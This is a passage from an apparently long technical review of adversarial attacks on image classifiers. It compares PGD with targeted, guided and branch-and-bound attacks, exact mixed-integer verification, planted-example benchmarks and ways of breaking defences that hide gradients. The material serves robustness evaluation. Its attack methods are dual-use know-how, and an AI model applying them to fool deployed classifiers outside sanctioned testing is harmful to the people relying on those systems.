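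Both variants need about as much computation as a single untargeted run. On the eight networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested without additional restarts, nine targeted runs took five to eight times as long as Variant A+. But a single run still follows only one path for each image. In the three-class example, cross-entropy and DLR both lead from the clean image to B, so Variant A fails there, as ordinary Auto-PGD does.

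## What stronger attacks show about the examples PGD misses

### The case that PGD misses little

The best-known evidence that PGD misses very little comes from Mądry and colleagues, whose paper made it the standard attack. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image on five handwritten digits and five CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked both an ordinary network and one trained to resist attack, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers, so they called PGD a "universal" adversary among attacks that use only gradients.

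They also measured the loss along the straight lines between the points where the runs ended. It was highest at the two ends of each line and lower in the middle, so the runs had stopped at separate peaks. To get from one peak to another, a run would first have to lower the loss, which gradient ascent avoids.

Two local maxima with the same cross-entropy loss can differ in whether the model classifies the input correctly, because no single loss value separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The final loss alone is therefore not always enough to tell whether a run fooled the model.

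Similar losses can also mean that every run failed in the same way. In the three-class example over 3,072 pixel values, a uniform random start leads to the reachable class less than once in a trillion runs. A hundred thousand runs would almost certainly all end at a point that is classified correctly with a loss of 0.65, although the opposite corner is misclassified with a loss of 1.03. Unlike the runs on real networks, whose end points were far apart, the example's failed runs all end at the same corner.

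The experiment puts a limit on how easy a missed adversarial example could be to find. If 100,000 runs on an image all fail, the chance of success per run is below 1 in 33,000 with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to the ten images tested.

The same paper's results on all 10,000 test digits show that runs on one image can end differently. A single run of 100 steps left the hardened digit network with 91.8% accuracy, and twenty runs left it with 89.3%, so twenty runs succeeded on about 250 images where one run failed. With a single run of 40 steps, accuracy was 93.2% under an untargeted attack, 92.7% under a targeted one, and 94.0% under PGD on the margin loss, the weakest of the three.

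### Separate targets with the same computation

Gowal and colleagues compared extra restarts with separate targets. In their simulation of random three-class linear classifiers, PGD failed only on inputs with a single reachable class. Its success rates imply that such inputs made up about half of those with an adversarial example.

On trained CIFAR-10 networks, each attack used 180,000 gradient evaluations per image. PGD made 180 runs of 1,000 steps, all on the same loss, while MultiTargeted made 20 runs aimed at each of the nine wrong classes. The setup favoured PGD, because its reported result was the best from a search over optimisers, losses (including the margin loss) and step sizes, while MultiTargeted used fixed settings.

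MultiTargeted still lowered accuracy more than PGD did. On the network trained with TRADES, accuracy was 53.70% under PGD and 53.07% under MultiTargeted. On a network from Mądry and colleagues, it was 44.51% and 44.05%. Combining all the attacks brought each accuracy only 0.02 percentage points below MultiTargeted's, so PGD fooled each network on at most two images that MultiTargeted had missed. At least one of the other attacks succeeded on 65 images that PGD had missed on the TRADES network, and on 48 that it had missed on the other.

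If all 180 runs fail on an image, the chance that any single run succeeds is below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. Each of those 113 images therefore has an adversarial example that PGD very rarely reaches from a random start. This is consistent with the restart experiment, because five CIFAR-10 images picked at random have only about a 2% chance of including one of the 48.

Most of the difference between a routine PGD test and the strongest result has other causes, though. On the TRADES leaderboard, a signed attack of 1,000 steps had left accuracy at 56.53%. Gowal and colleagues lowered it by 2.48 points, to 54.05%, with the same number of gradient evaluations by tuning the attack and splitting the evaluations into 20 runs of 50 steps. Using 180 times as much computation lowered it another 0.35 points, to 53.70%, and using separate targets lowered it another 0.63 points, to 53.07%.

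Ten runs of 20-step PGD left the network from Mądry and colleagues with 45.21% accuracy, and all the attacks combined left it with 44.03%. The claim that PGD is universal was therefore only slightly wrong for that network, since the combined attacks lowered accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

Even when MultiTargeted ran separate attacks toward only the two most likely wrong classes, it clearly beat PGD with equal computation on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks in the study. This suggests that the class whose adversarial examples PGD misses is often among the most likely wrong classes. However, the comparison isolates the effect of class choice better than the effect of the first direction, because a targeted run keeps its target at every step.

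### Why digit networks behave differently

On handwritten digits the order reversed, and a tester gains more from restarting PGD than from trying different target classes. With 1.8 million gradient evaluations per image, PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.43%. All the attacks together reduced it to 88.18%, so the others found adversarial examples for only three images that 1,800 PGD runs had missed.

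Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the digit network's curvature. They tested the explanation on three digit networks, with 180,000 gradient evaluations per image:

| Digit network | PGD | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted, nine times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Their own, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Their own, much smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

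The small network behaves most linearly, and it is the only one on which using separate targets did better with the same amount of computation, which fits the explanation. But the comparison covers only three networks, and the small one is also much easier to attack, so the difference in linearity may not be the whole reason.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Sriramanan and colleagues attacked the TRADES network with a series of attacks that lead from plain PGD to their guided attack, GAMA, which starts by rewarding any change in the output probabilities. A lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

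| Attack | 100 steps, one run | 100 steps, five runs | 10 steps, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% | 55.27% | 56.70% |
| PGD, margin on logits | 54.19% | 54.07% | 55.04% |
| PGD, margin on probabilities | 53.94% | 53.80% | 54.87% |
| PGD, probability margin and guiding term | 53.73% | 53.54% | 54.96% |
| GAMA | 53.29% | 53.17% | 54.95% |

In a single run of 100 steps, GAMA lowers accuracy by 2.32 points more than plain PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss accounts for 1.42 points, and computing the margin on probabilities accounts for another 0.25. Together, these two changes provide 72% of the gain before the guiding term is added. Adding the term contributes 0.21 points. The remaining 0.44 come from the complete attack, which fades the term out and starts at a random corner of the ball.

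These figures do not isolate the effect of the first direction, because changing the loss also changes every later direction and what counts as progress. The ten-step results fit poorly with the claim that the guiding term helps by improving the start of the run. A short run has less time to recover from a bad start, so the term should help most there, yet adding it slightly weakened the attack, raising accuracy by 0.09 points. This may be because the ten-step version keeps the term at a constant weight, so it still competes with the margin at the end.

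In the earlier tests on the same network, tuned PGD left 5,370 of 10,000 images correctly classified after 180,000 gradient evaluations per image. One GAMA run with 100 evaluations left 5,329. This single short run, with a different loss and starting point, therefore found adversarial examples for at least 41 images that had survived 180 PGD restarts, so those examples were not inherently hard to reach. A version of GAMA with five targets and 500 evaluations lowered accuracy to 53.09%, practically the same as MultiTargeted with 360 times as many evaluations.

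Sriramanan and colleagues repeated the main comparison on ten hardened CIFAR-10 networks. A single GAMA run reduced accuracy by 2.05 to 5.44 points more than a single PGD run of the same length. With 500 gradient evaluations each, five GAMA restarts and five separate targets came within 0.21 points of each other on every network, and neither was consistently stronger. This is consistent with their view that the guided loss has much the same effect as separate targets, although two attacks that fool the model equally often may do so on different images.

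### Why the failure matters only for hardened networks

PGD can fool an ordinary network on every image, which leaves no failures for a stronger attack to reveal. In tests by Sriramanan and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network with normal training classified 92.30% of clean images correctly, and seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

The linear picture explains why. In an ordinary network, the ball around an image probably includes points from most wrong classes, so PGD can succeed by moving towards almost any of them. Robust training pushes the decision boundaries outwards until, for some images, only one or two wrong classes remain inside the ball. Those are the cases in which PGD failed in the simulation with random classifiers.

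### Rankings that change under a stronger attack

PGD misses a larger share of adversarial examples on some networks than on others, so testers can't rely on it to decide which network is more robust. Of the ten networks that Sriramanan and colleagues attacked, a wide network from Wang and colleagues had the highest accuracy under PGD, at 62.63%. Under one GAMA run, its accuracy fell to 57.19%, which put it third. The two networks that overtook it fell only from 61.86% to 59.81% and from 59.93% to 57.51%.

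Gowal and colleagues found a similar change on ImageNet, with ε = 16/255. They attacked two versions of the same network, one with extra "denoise" blocks meant to clean up its internal signals. The denoising version looked more robust under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

Their explanation is that the denoising version has fewer classes that an attack can reach. Its developers had trained both networks against attacks aimed at random classes and had shown that the denoising version resists such attacks better. Such a network could still have one class that is easy to reach, even if most are not. PGD would often move toward a class it can't reach, and the tester would count the failure as robustness.

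### Reachable classes far down the list

AutoAttack includes runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes, so it should already find many of the adversarial examples that PGD misses through a poor choice of class. Melamed and colleagues looked for the examples it still misses with their own attack, MALT, which also makes nine targeted runs but picks the target classes by estimated distance. They ran both attacks on four hardened networks for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet.

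MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on a few more. The networks' accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack. With 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and 5,000 ImageNet images per network, MALT had 12 extra successes on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet, out of 65,000 attempts in total. Random variation between runs can change the result on a few images, so for CIFAR-100 the MALT paper counted only images where the successful target class was outside the nine most likely classes.

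The two ImageNet photographs from earlier, whose successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd, belong to this handful. The totals show that such unlikely classes rarely decide the result, at least among the cases that either attack can find. When Melamed and colleagues extended the ranking from 100 candidate classes to all of ImageNet's, the accuracy of the network they tested stayed at 59.84%.

These small numbers measure what AutoAttack misses. They reveal little about what PGD misses, because a single untargeted run doesn't go on to try nine target classes as AutoAttack does. MALT's larger advantage was speed. It took about a fifth of AutoAttack's running time on ImageNet, and between a quarter and a third on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack's early attacks succeed on more images and it can skip the slow attacks for those images.

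The number of classes probably matters too. When Sriramanan and colleagues gave GAMA separate targets, the attack improved clearly on the first 1,000 ImageNet images but only marginally on CIFAR-10 and digits.

### Rough loss surfaces and better starting points

A gradient can also point the wrong way when no second class is involved. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, plotted the loss around clean images along the direction of a successful perturbation and a random direction at right angles to it. On hardened networks, the loss often did not rise fastest towards the adversarial example. In those cases, a run that follows the local gradient would start in a poor direction.

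Their own attack averages gradients from many noisy points during the run, which smooths out small bumps. It succeeded 21.4 percentage points more often than PGD on one network, but only 0.2 points more often on another. Around images, the first network had gradients close to zero and sharp spikes in its loss surface, while the second was smooth. The large gain therefore came from repairing noisy gradients, which is a different problem from having a clear gradient that points towards a class the attack cannot reach. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, where spikes are less of a concern, averaging lowered accuracy under attack from 59.3% to 58.0%.

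Another test in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting point. Schwinn and colleagues combined PGD with output-diversified starts, in which two initial steps push the logits in a random direction. The main attack was otherwise unchanged. The new starts lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points on four hardened CIFAR-10 networks, but by at most 0.2 points on images of digits and clothing.

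| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | PGD, diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast single-step training | 43.4% | 42.3% |
| PGD training | 48.4% | 47.2% |
| TRADES | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| Restricted hidden space | 27.1% | 25.1% |

These results fit the linear explanation, which predicts a real benefit on photographs and almost none on digits. The evidence is modest, because each accuracy rests on 1,000 images and the gain on the TRADES network is only 18 images. The PGD baseline on that network also looks weak. Sriramanan and colleagues lowered accuracy on the full test set to 55.61% with a single run of 100 steps, while PGD in this study left accuracy higher with 2,000 evaluations per image. The random sample explains part of the gap, since accuracy after the one-step attack was also about two points higher on the sample than on the full set. A new start can also help for reasons unrelated to the choice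 of class, for example by moving the run away from a flat region.

### Training with a single step

Adversarial training can save time by using one gradient step per image, but the attack then has no later steps to correct a bad first direction. If that direction leads towards an unreachable class, the network trains on an image that does not fool it.

Sriramanan and colleagues put their guiding term into such a method, Guided Adversarial Training (GAT). For every CIFAR-10 image, GAT adds corner noise of half the permitted size and takes one signed step of size ε. The step increases the cross-entropy loss plus the guiding term, except that every other training iteration leaves the term out for variety. They compared the result with FBF, the strongest earlier single-step method they knew, and with two multi-step methods. All the networks below have the same architecture, ResNet-18:

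| Training method | Steps per image | Clean accuracy | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBF | 1 | 82.83% | 46.03% | 43.12% |
| GAT | 1 | 80.49% | 53.08% | 47.30% |
| PGD training | several | 82.67% | 46.96% | 44.57% |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.73% | 52.16% | 48.75% |
| TRADES with guided attacks | 10 | 81.32% | 53.22% | 49.62% |

Under AutoAttack, GAT beats FBF by 4.18 points and also beats ordinary PGD training. On a larger network, its margin over FBF grows to 7.13 points. With ten steps, the guided attack helps much less, adding 0.87 points to TRADES on the small network and 0.14 on the large one. Sriramanan and colleagues give the natural explanation that a better direction helps most when the attack takes only one step.

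GAT differs from FBF in its training loss as well as its attack, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. GAT penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, which makes the network smoother, while FBF has no such penalty. TRADES already penalises differences of this kind, so adding guided attacks to it changes little except the attack, and the gain is small. The penalty could therefore account for much of GAT's advantage. Separating the two effects would require training with the penalty and an unguided step.

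PGD can also rank networks in the wrong order. After 500 steps of PGD, the GAT network looks 0.92 points more robust than the one trained with plain TRADES, but under AutoAttack it is 1.45 points less robust. The two tests differ by 5.78 points for the GAT network and 2.39 for the network trained with PGD.

### Choosing a class without gradients

In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) studied attackers who see only the model's output probabilities. Such an attacker tries small changes to the image and keeps the ones that lower the true class's probability. Tariolle and Yger argue that the probability taken from the true class spreads over many wrong classes, so the image drifts from one to another, which they call class drift, and the attack wastes queries. To address this, they run the attack untargeted for a few iterations, then fix the leading wrong class as the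 target for the rest of the attack.

On ordinary ImageNet networks, the remedy helped the weaker attacks. Against ResNet-50, with 100 images and 10,000 iterations, it raised the success rate of SimBA, which tests one small change at a time, from 43% to 70%. It also raised Square Attack's rate from 81% to 94% when that attack used cross-entropy. With the margin loss and a larger budget, Square Attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with or without the remedy, since that loss already tracks the leading wrong class. This is a second setting in which cross-entropy weakens an attack by spreading its effort over many classes.

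The choice of target class mattered a great deal. With a random wrong class as the target, SimBA's success rate fell to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%. The most likely wrong class on the clean image worked nearly as well as the one picked after some exploration, so it is usually a sensible target for ordinary networks.

Tariolle and Yger found no significant benefit from targeting on two hardened ImageNet networks. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, regardless of targeting. On the hardened ResNet-50, most images were either successfully attacked within 100 iterations or resisted attack for the whole budget, and nearly the same images resisted with and without a target. Tariolle and Yger infer that these images are infeasible to attack, so no choice of target could help.

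The experiment does not fully support that inference. The method targets whichever wrong class is leading, but in the three-class example no permitted change can produce the leading class. Even the "oracle" used as a benchmark was the class where an untargeted run had ended. None of the attacks targeted a less likely class that might have been reachable. The sample was also small. If the failure affects 1% of images, a set of 50 would contain an average of 0.5 affected images. The null result shows that drift is not what limits these attacks on hardened networks, but they may still choose the wrong target class.

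### Testing since AutoAttack

AutoAttack replaced PGD as the usual final test after 2020, when Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published defences that had no random components. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that the measured accuracy was lower than originally claimed for all but one defence. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight. A poor choice of target class is unlikely to explain gaps that large, because attacking each class separately lowered accuracy by about half a point more than well-tuned PGD did. The original tests differed in their settings, and some of the defences disturbed the gradients.

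Researchers still use PGD during training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) runs it on validation images after every pass through the training data to decide when to stop, then tests the finished models with Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that robust accuracy became popular as accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack, and that such figures are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings.

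Researchers are still looking for single attacks that come closer to AutoAttack's strength. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) builds one with a loss based on the margin between class probabilities. It presents this loss as new, although GAMA had used the same margin four years earlier. The attack needs little enough computation to be run on a million images. Hardened ImageNet networks gave significantly different results on those images than on the usual test set. Both a weak attack and a small test set can therefore make a robustness figure inaccurate.

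Some testers use weaker attacks to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a reduced AutoAttack with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses the full version. That difference is about as large as the gain from using separate targets instead of tuned PGD on CIFAR-10. The paper argues that comparisons between its models remain fair because they are all tested with the same attack. This is true only if the reduced attack misses about as many adversarial examples on each model, and PGD missed different numbers on the networks trained with GAT and TRADES.

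## Checks against adversarial examples known to exist

If PGD fools a network on 500 images and a stronger attack fools it on those and 20 more, PGD missed at least 20 adversarial examples. It may have missed many more, because the comparison leaves out every example that both attacks missed. Counting all the misses requires knowing which images have an adversarial example in the ball, whether or not an attack can find it. Researchers have learned this by searching the ball exactly and by training networks to misclassify a point chosen in advance.

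### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

Many image classifiers alternate linear layers with ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units are on and off, the whole network is linear, and standard software can find the highest margin loss exactly. The problem is difficult because different points in the ball turn on different units.

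Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each switch with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. They first compute limits l and u on the unit's input v over the whole ball. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off, and if l is at least zero, it is always on. Otherwise the output h has to satisfy four constraints:

h ≥ v, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ v − l(1 − a)

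With a = 0, the second and third constraints force h to be 0. With a = 1, the first and fourth force h to equal v. The ε-ball and the pixel range are linear constraints too, and more 0-or-1 variables select the highest wrong-class logit. The last constraint requires this logit to exceed the true class's. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution includes the pixel values of an adversarial example, and proving that no solution exists proves that the ball contains no adversarial examples.

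With k undecided units there are 2^k on-off patterns, but the solver rarely has to try them all. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve but allows outputs the real network can't produce. For example, a unit with l = −2, u = 3 and an input of 0 may then output anything up to 1.2, although its true output is 0. If no misclassification is possible in this relaxed problem, none is possible in the real network. Otherwise, the solver fixes a unit as on in one subproblem and off in another, and repeats the test on both. This procedure, called branch and bound, does not follow a gradient from a starting point, so it can't miss an adversarial example because of a bad first direction.

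In one digit-recognition network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 were undecided at ε = 0.1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1). The solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching.

### How many examples PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and the solver on the same networks, using all 10,000 test images. For five digit networks, the solver settled every image. The counts below follow from their published error rates, after subtracting the images that each network misclassifies without an attack:

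| Digit network | ε | Images with an adversarial example | Found by PGD | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained against PGD | 0.1 | 572 | 501 | 71 (12%) |
| Convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 27 (11%) |
| Same design | 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 114 (18%) |
| Same design | 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 309 (21%) |
| Same design | 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 976 (43%) |

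On the last network, accuracy was 60.78% under PGD, but the true robust accuracy was 51.02%. The solver also found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the solver ran out of time for some images, so the number of misses is known only within a range. PGD missed between 161 and 197 examples on the smaller network at ε = 2/255, and between 77 and 108 on the larger one at ε = 8/255.

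One PGD attack missed these examples, and more restarts would probably find some of them. An exact method can also do worse than PGD if it has to stop early. With the free solver GLPK and a limit of 20 minutes per image, Tjeng and colleagues' method gave an error rate of only 3.50% on the convolutional network at ε = 0.1, compared with 4.11% for PGD and 4.38% for the commercial solver used for the table.

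Most of the exact counts come from networks whose training made them easy to prove robust. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the same convolutional design against PGD at ε = 0.1, the average number of undecided ReLUs rose from 121 to 546. The solver took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5 and left 300 images unsettled, so PGD missed between 11 and 311 adversarial examples on that network. Testers usually want to evaluate networks trained this way, but the exact method gives only a wide range here.

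Tjeng and colleagues also compared PGD's success with the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example, giving PGD one random start per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They had expected this, reasoning that the gradient leads to a more distant example from a smaller part of the ball. But distance alone would not stop PGD in a linear network with a single wrong class, so the decline requires a nonlinear network or competing classes, and the comparison does not show which was responsible.

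### Searching where gradient attacks fail

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns the search over on-off patterns into an attack called BaB-Attack. Verifiers, which try to prove robustness, usually branch first on the subproblem with the worst bound, which makes the search wide but shallow. BaB-Attack is designed to go deep quickly. It fixes eight ReLUs at a time, splitting each subproblem into 256, and computes a lower bound on the gap in each. Subproblems with a positive bound cannot contain an adversarial example, so it discards them and samples from the rest, favouring those with the lowest bounds. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising ones.

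A second search runs in parallel and starts from near misses, inputs that almost fool the network. The first near misses come from PGD with output-diversified starts. The search takes one near miss, frees the ReLUs whose states differ among the near misses, and keeps the rest fixed. The solver then searches for a better setting of the free ReLUs.

Zhang and colleagues used this attack only on images that nothing else could settle. PGD aimed at separate target classes had failed on them, as had PGD with output-diversified starts, both with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. AutoAttack had failed too, and a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, could not prove that the ball contained no adversarial example. Both the plain mixed-integer solver and BaB-Attack had up to an hour per image:

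| Network | Fooled by the standard attacks | Unsettled | Fooled by the plain solver | Fooled by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| Digits B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 unsettled images. Square Attack, the most successful of six further attacks, found them for only seven, even with a larger budget than it has in AutoAttack. The standard attacks had already fooled 13,430 images, so they missed at least 0.7% of the vulnerable images. The share would be 19% if every unsettled image had an adversarial example.

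The range is much narrower for digit network A. The standard attacks left its accuracy at 82.18%, BaB-Attack lowered it to 81.98%, and the verifier proved that it cannot fall below 81.71%. A thorough gradient-based test was therefore wrong by less than half a percentage point on that network. We can't conclude the same for CIFAR-10 network F, whose true accuracy under attack could be anywhere between 9.00% and 20.81%.

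Many of the examples that BaB-Attack found were close to inputs that gradient attacks could produce, at least in their on-off patterns. On digit network B, the search from the top succeeded on six images by itself and on 31 when combined with the search around near misses. Even where every attack failed, BaB-Attack usually ended with a smaller gap than the gradient attacks, so in those cases the gradient attacks had not found the highest margin loss in the ball.

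### Planting an example and hiding it

A tester who plants an adversarial example knows that it exists without searching for it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* used planted examples to expose weak attacks, so a strong attack was supposed to find them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) hid its examples from strong attacks as well, because it was designed to test verifiers. In a 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported that it had proved every case in one set of tests. The proofs were faulty, but no competitor found a counterexample that would have exposed them.

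Zhou and colleagues built 26 small networks and planted ten adversarial examples in each. Each input is a list of only 10, 25 or 75 random numbers, with a random label. A planted perturbation moves every number up or down at random by between 98% and 100% of ε, so it lies close to a random corner of the ball. For inputs of 25 numbers, the ball has about 33.5 million corners.

Training then has two conflicting goals. The first is to make the network misclassify the planted point, but the loss for this goal has no further effect once the wrong logit leads by 0.01. Zhou and colleagues found that a larger lead makes the example easier for attacks to find. The second goal is to make the network classify correctly every other point that PGD reaches, using adversarial training with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. Since learning from a new perturbation tends to undo what the network learned from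 earlier ones, each round of training also reuses the perturbations from up to 300 recent rounds. In tests on one network design with different input sizes and values of ε, training that used only the newest perturbation hid no examples.

After training, the network misclassified all 260 planted points as intended. Zhou and colleagues attacked the same balls with AutoAttack and with PGD, this time using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million gradient evaluations per input. In 206 of the 260 balls, neither attack found any adversarial example. In two of the other 54, the network already misclassified the clean input. The finished benchmark keeps only the 206 hidden examples, so these attacks have a success rate of zero on it by construction.

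A systematic search can still find a few of the hidden examples. In two networks with smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLUs, α,β-CROWN searched by dividing the ball into smaller boxes. It found the only hidden example in one network and three of the ten in the other, which is an average of 65% per network but four of eleven examples in total. For most of the other designs, verifiers found few or none.

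The 79% miss rate is weak evidence about ordinary networks, because these networks were trained to make PGD fail in this way. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 (ε = 0.5) and 0.00073 (ε = 0.2) from an input that the network classifies correctly. Tjeng and colleagues had already noted that a network could appear robust under PGD if training placed many adversarial examples just inside the ball. Ordinary adversarial training also favors mistakes that PGD misses, because it corrects only the ones PGD finds, but the effect is weaker because it does not reward the network for keeping any particular mistake.

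The benchmark also revealed bugs in three established verifiers, which matters when exact search is used as ground truth. If a solver finds an adversarial example that an attack missed, anyone can check it with certainty, but a proof that no example exists depends on the software being correct. The bug in α,β-CROWN was a faulty calculation for average-pooling layers, which the networks of Zhang and colleagues do not contain.

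SoundnessBench is now part of the yearly competition for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that all SoundnessBench instances have counterexamples, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a version that adds a residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers.

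### Large networks and competing classes

Exact search remains out of reach for most of the networks that testers attack with PGD. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, noted that mixed-integer methods did not scale to large networks. The problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), verifiers still have to choose between approximate bounds and a slower, complete search. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the mixed-integer encoding also requires a piecewise-linear network, while branch and bound can handle other kinds if suitable bounds exist.

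Whether a search finishes depends on more than the network's size. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But training had already fixed most of those ReLUs, and the network classified only 27% of clean images correctly. Zhang and colleagues intend their attack for models that verifiers can handle, not for large vision models. None of these tests covers a network for ImageNet, where a thousand classes give a run the most chances to head towards the wrong one.

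The tests also do not establish how often the first direction led towards an unreachable class. This cannot happen in the networks of Zhou and colleagues, which have only two classes and therefore only one wrong answer. PGD fails there because the misclassified region is tiny or because the gradient does not lead to it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the images had already withstood separate runs aimed at different wrong classes, so a poor choice of class is unlikely to explain why those runs missed the 88 examples that BaB-Attack found.

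Competition between classes is more plausible in the digit networks of Tjeng and colleagues. Before the main search, their method rules out classes that it can prove never have the highest logit anywhere in the ball. For the convolutional design, it ruled out an average of 6.6 of the ten classes at ε = 0.1 but only 2.7 at ε = 0.4, so more classes remained possible on the network where PGD missed the most. This is weak evidence for competition, because the bounds also become looser as the ball grows, and a class that the method fails to rule out may still be unreachable. A more direct test would take each example that the solver found and PGD missed, and run a targeted attack toward its class from the same starting point.

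## Telling a wrong direction from other causes of a failed attack

If a targeted run fools the model after ordinary PGD has failed, PGD may have started towards the wrong class. But PGD can fail for other reasons, and a targeted run also fixes some of those. Most other causes can be found by checking the gradient, the loss during the run or the attack's code, but a run that starts in a wrong direction can look normal in all three.

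### Gradients that a defence hides

A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences presented at one machine-learning conference as resistant to an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. After the researchers repaired the gradients, iterated attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

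The repair depends on how the defence hides the gradient. Some defences process the image with a function g that has no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. The attack then uses g as usual to compute the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If g changes the image only slightly, the approximation can be the identity, and the attack simply uses the gradient of the undefended network f at the processed image:

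∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ (∇f)(g(x))

Other defences transform the image at random. Any single gradient then reflects only one random draw, so the attack averages the gradient over many draws. A defence can also clean the image in a long loop of computations, and the gradient then vanishes or explodes when propagated back through the loop. In that case, the attack searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, so it can skip the loop.

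Athalye and colleagues list five signs of hidden gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger ε does not raise the success rate, as happened with Llama 3.2 Vision in the first section.

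Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless came to mistake the list for a sufficient test.

A wrong first direction can occur without any of the five signs. In the three-class example spread over 3,072 pixel values, PGD moves towards the unreachable class B and misses the reachable class C. The iterated attack does no worse than a single step, and random sampling almost never finds C. A larger ε helps because B lies just outside the original ball.

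### Gradients that vanish

When a model is extremely confident, the computer can round its cross-entropy gradient to zero, as the second section described. You can recognise this problem when all or nearly all of the gradient's entries are exactly zero. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network to be this confident. A loss computed directly from the logits, such as the margin loss, avoids the problem.

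Leaving out the sign operation can have a similar effect. The original tests of two defences that try to detect adversarial inputs used raw gradients, which barely moved the images.

### Margin terms of unequal size

The gradient of the margin loss has two terms, one that raises the logit of the leading wrong class and one that lowers the logit of the true class. For some pixels the two terms have opposite signs, and the larger one determines whether the pixel's value rises or falls. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that one term can dominate so strongly that the attack goes in the wrong direction.

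They illustrate this with one input value, two classes and ε = 2. At the clean input, the true-class term is much larger and leads the attack to +2, where the model still classifies the input correctly. The wrong-class term alone would have led it to −2, where the model misclassifies the input. There is only one wrong class, so the attack can't have failed by targeting the wrong class. This failure requires a nonlinear model, because in a linear model the sum of the two terms points in the best direction, however unequal they are.

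Their imbalance ratio uses only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. For each term, they add up the absolute margin gradient over the pixels where that term is larger in magnitude, then divide the larger total by the smaller. Suppose the wrong-class term is (3, −1, 1) and the true-class term is (−1, 4, 2). The wrong-class term is larger by 2 at the first pixel, and the true-class term is larger by 3 at the second. The third pixel doesn't count because both terms are positive there, so the ratio is 3/2 = 1.5.

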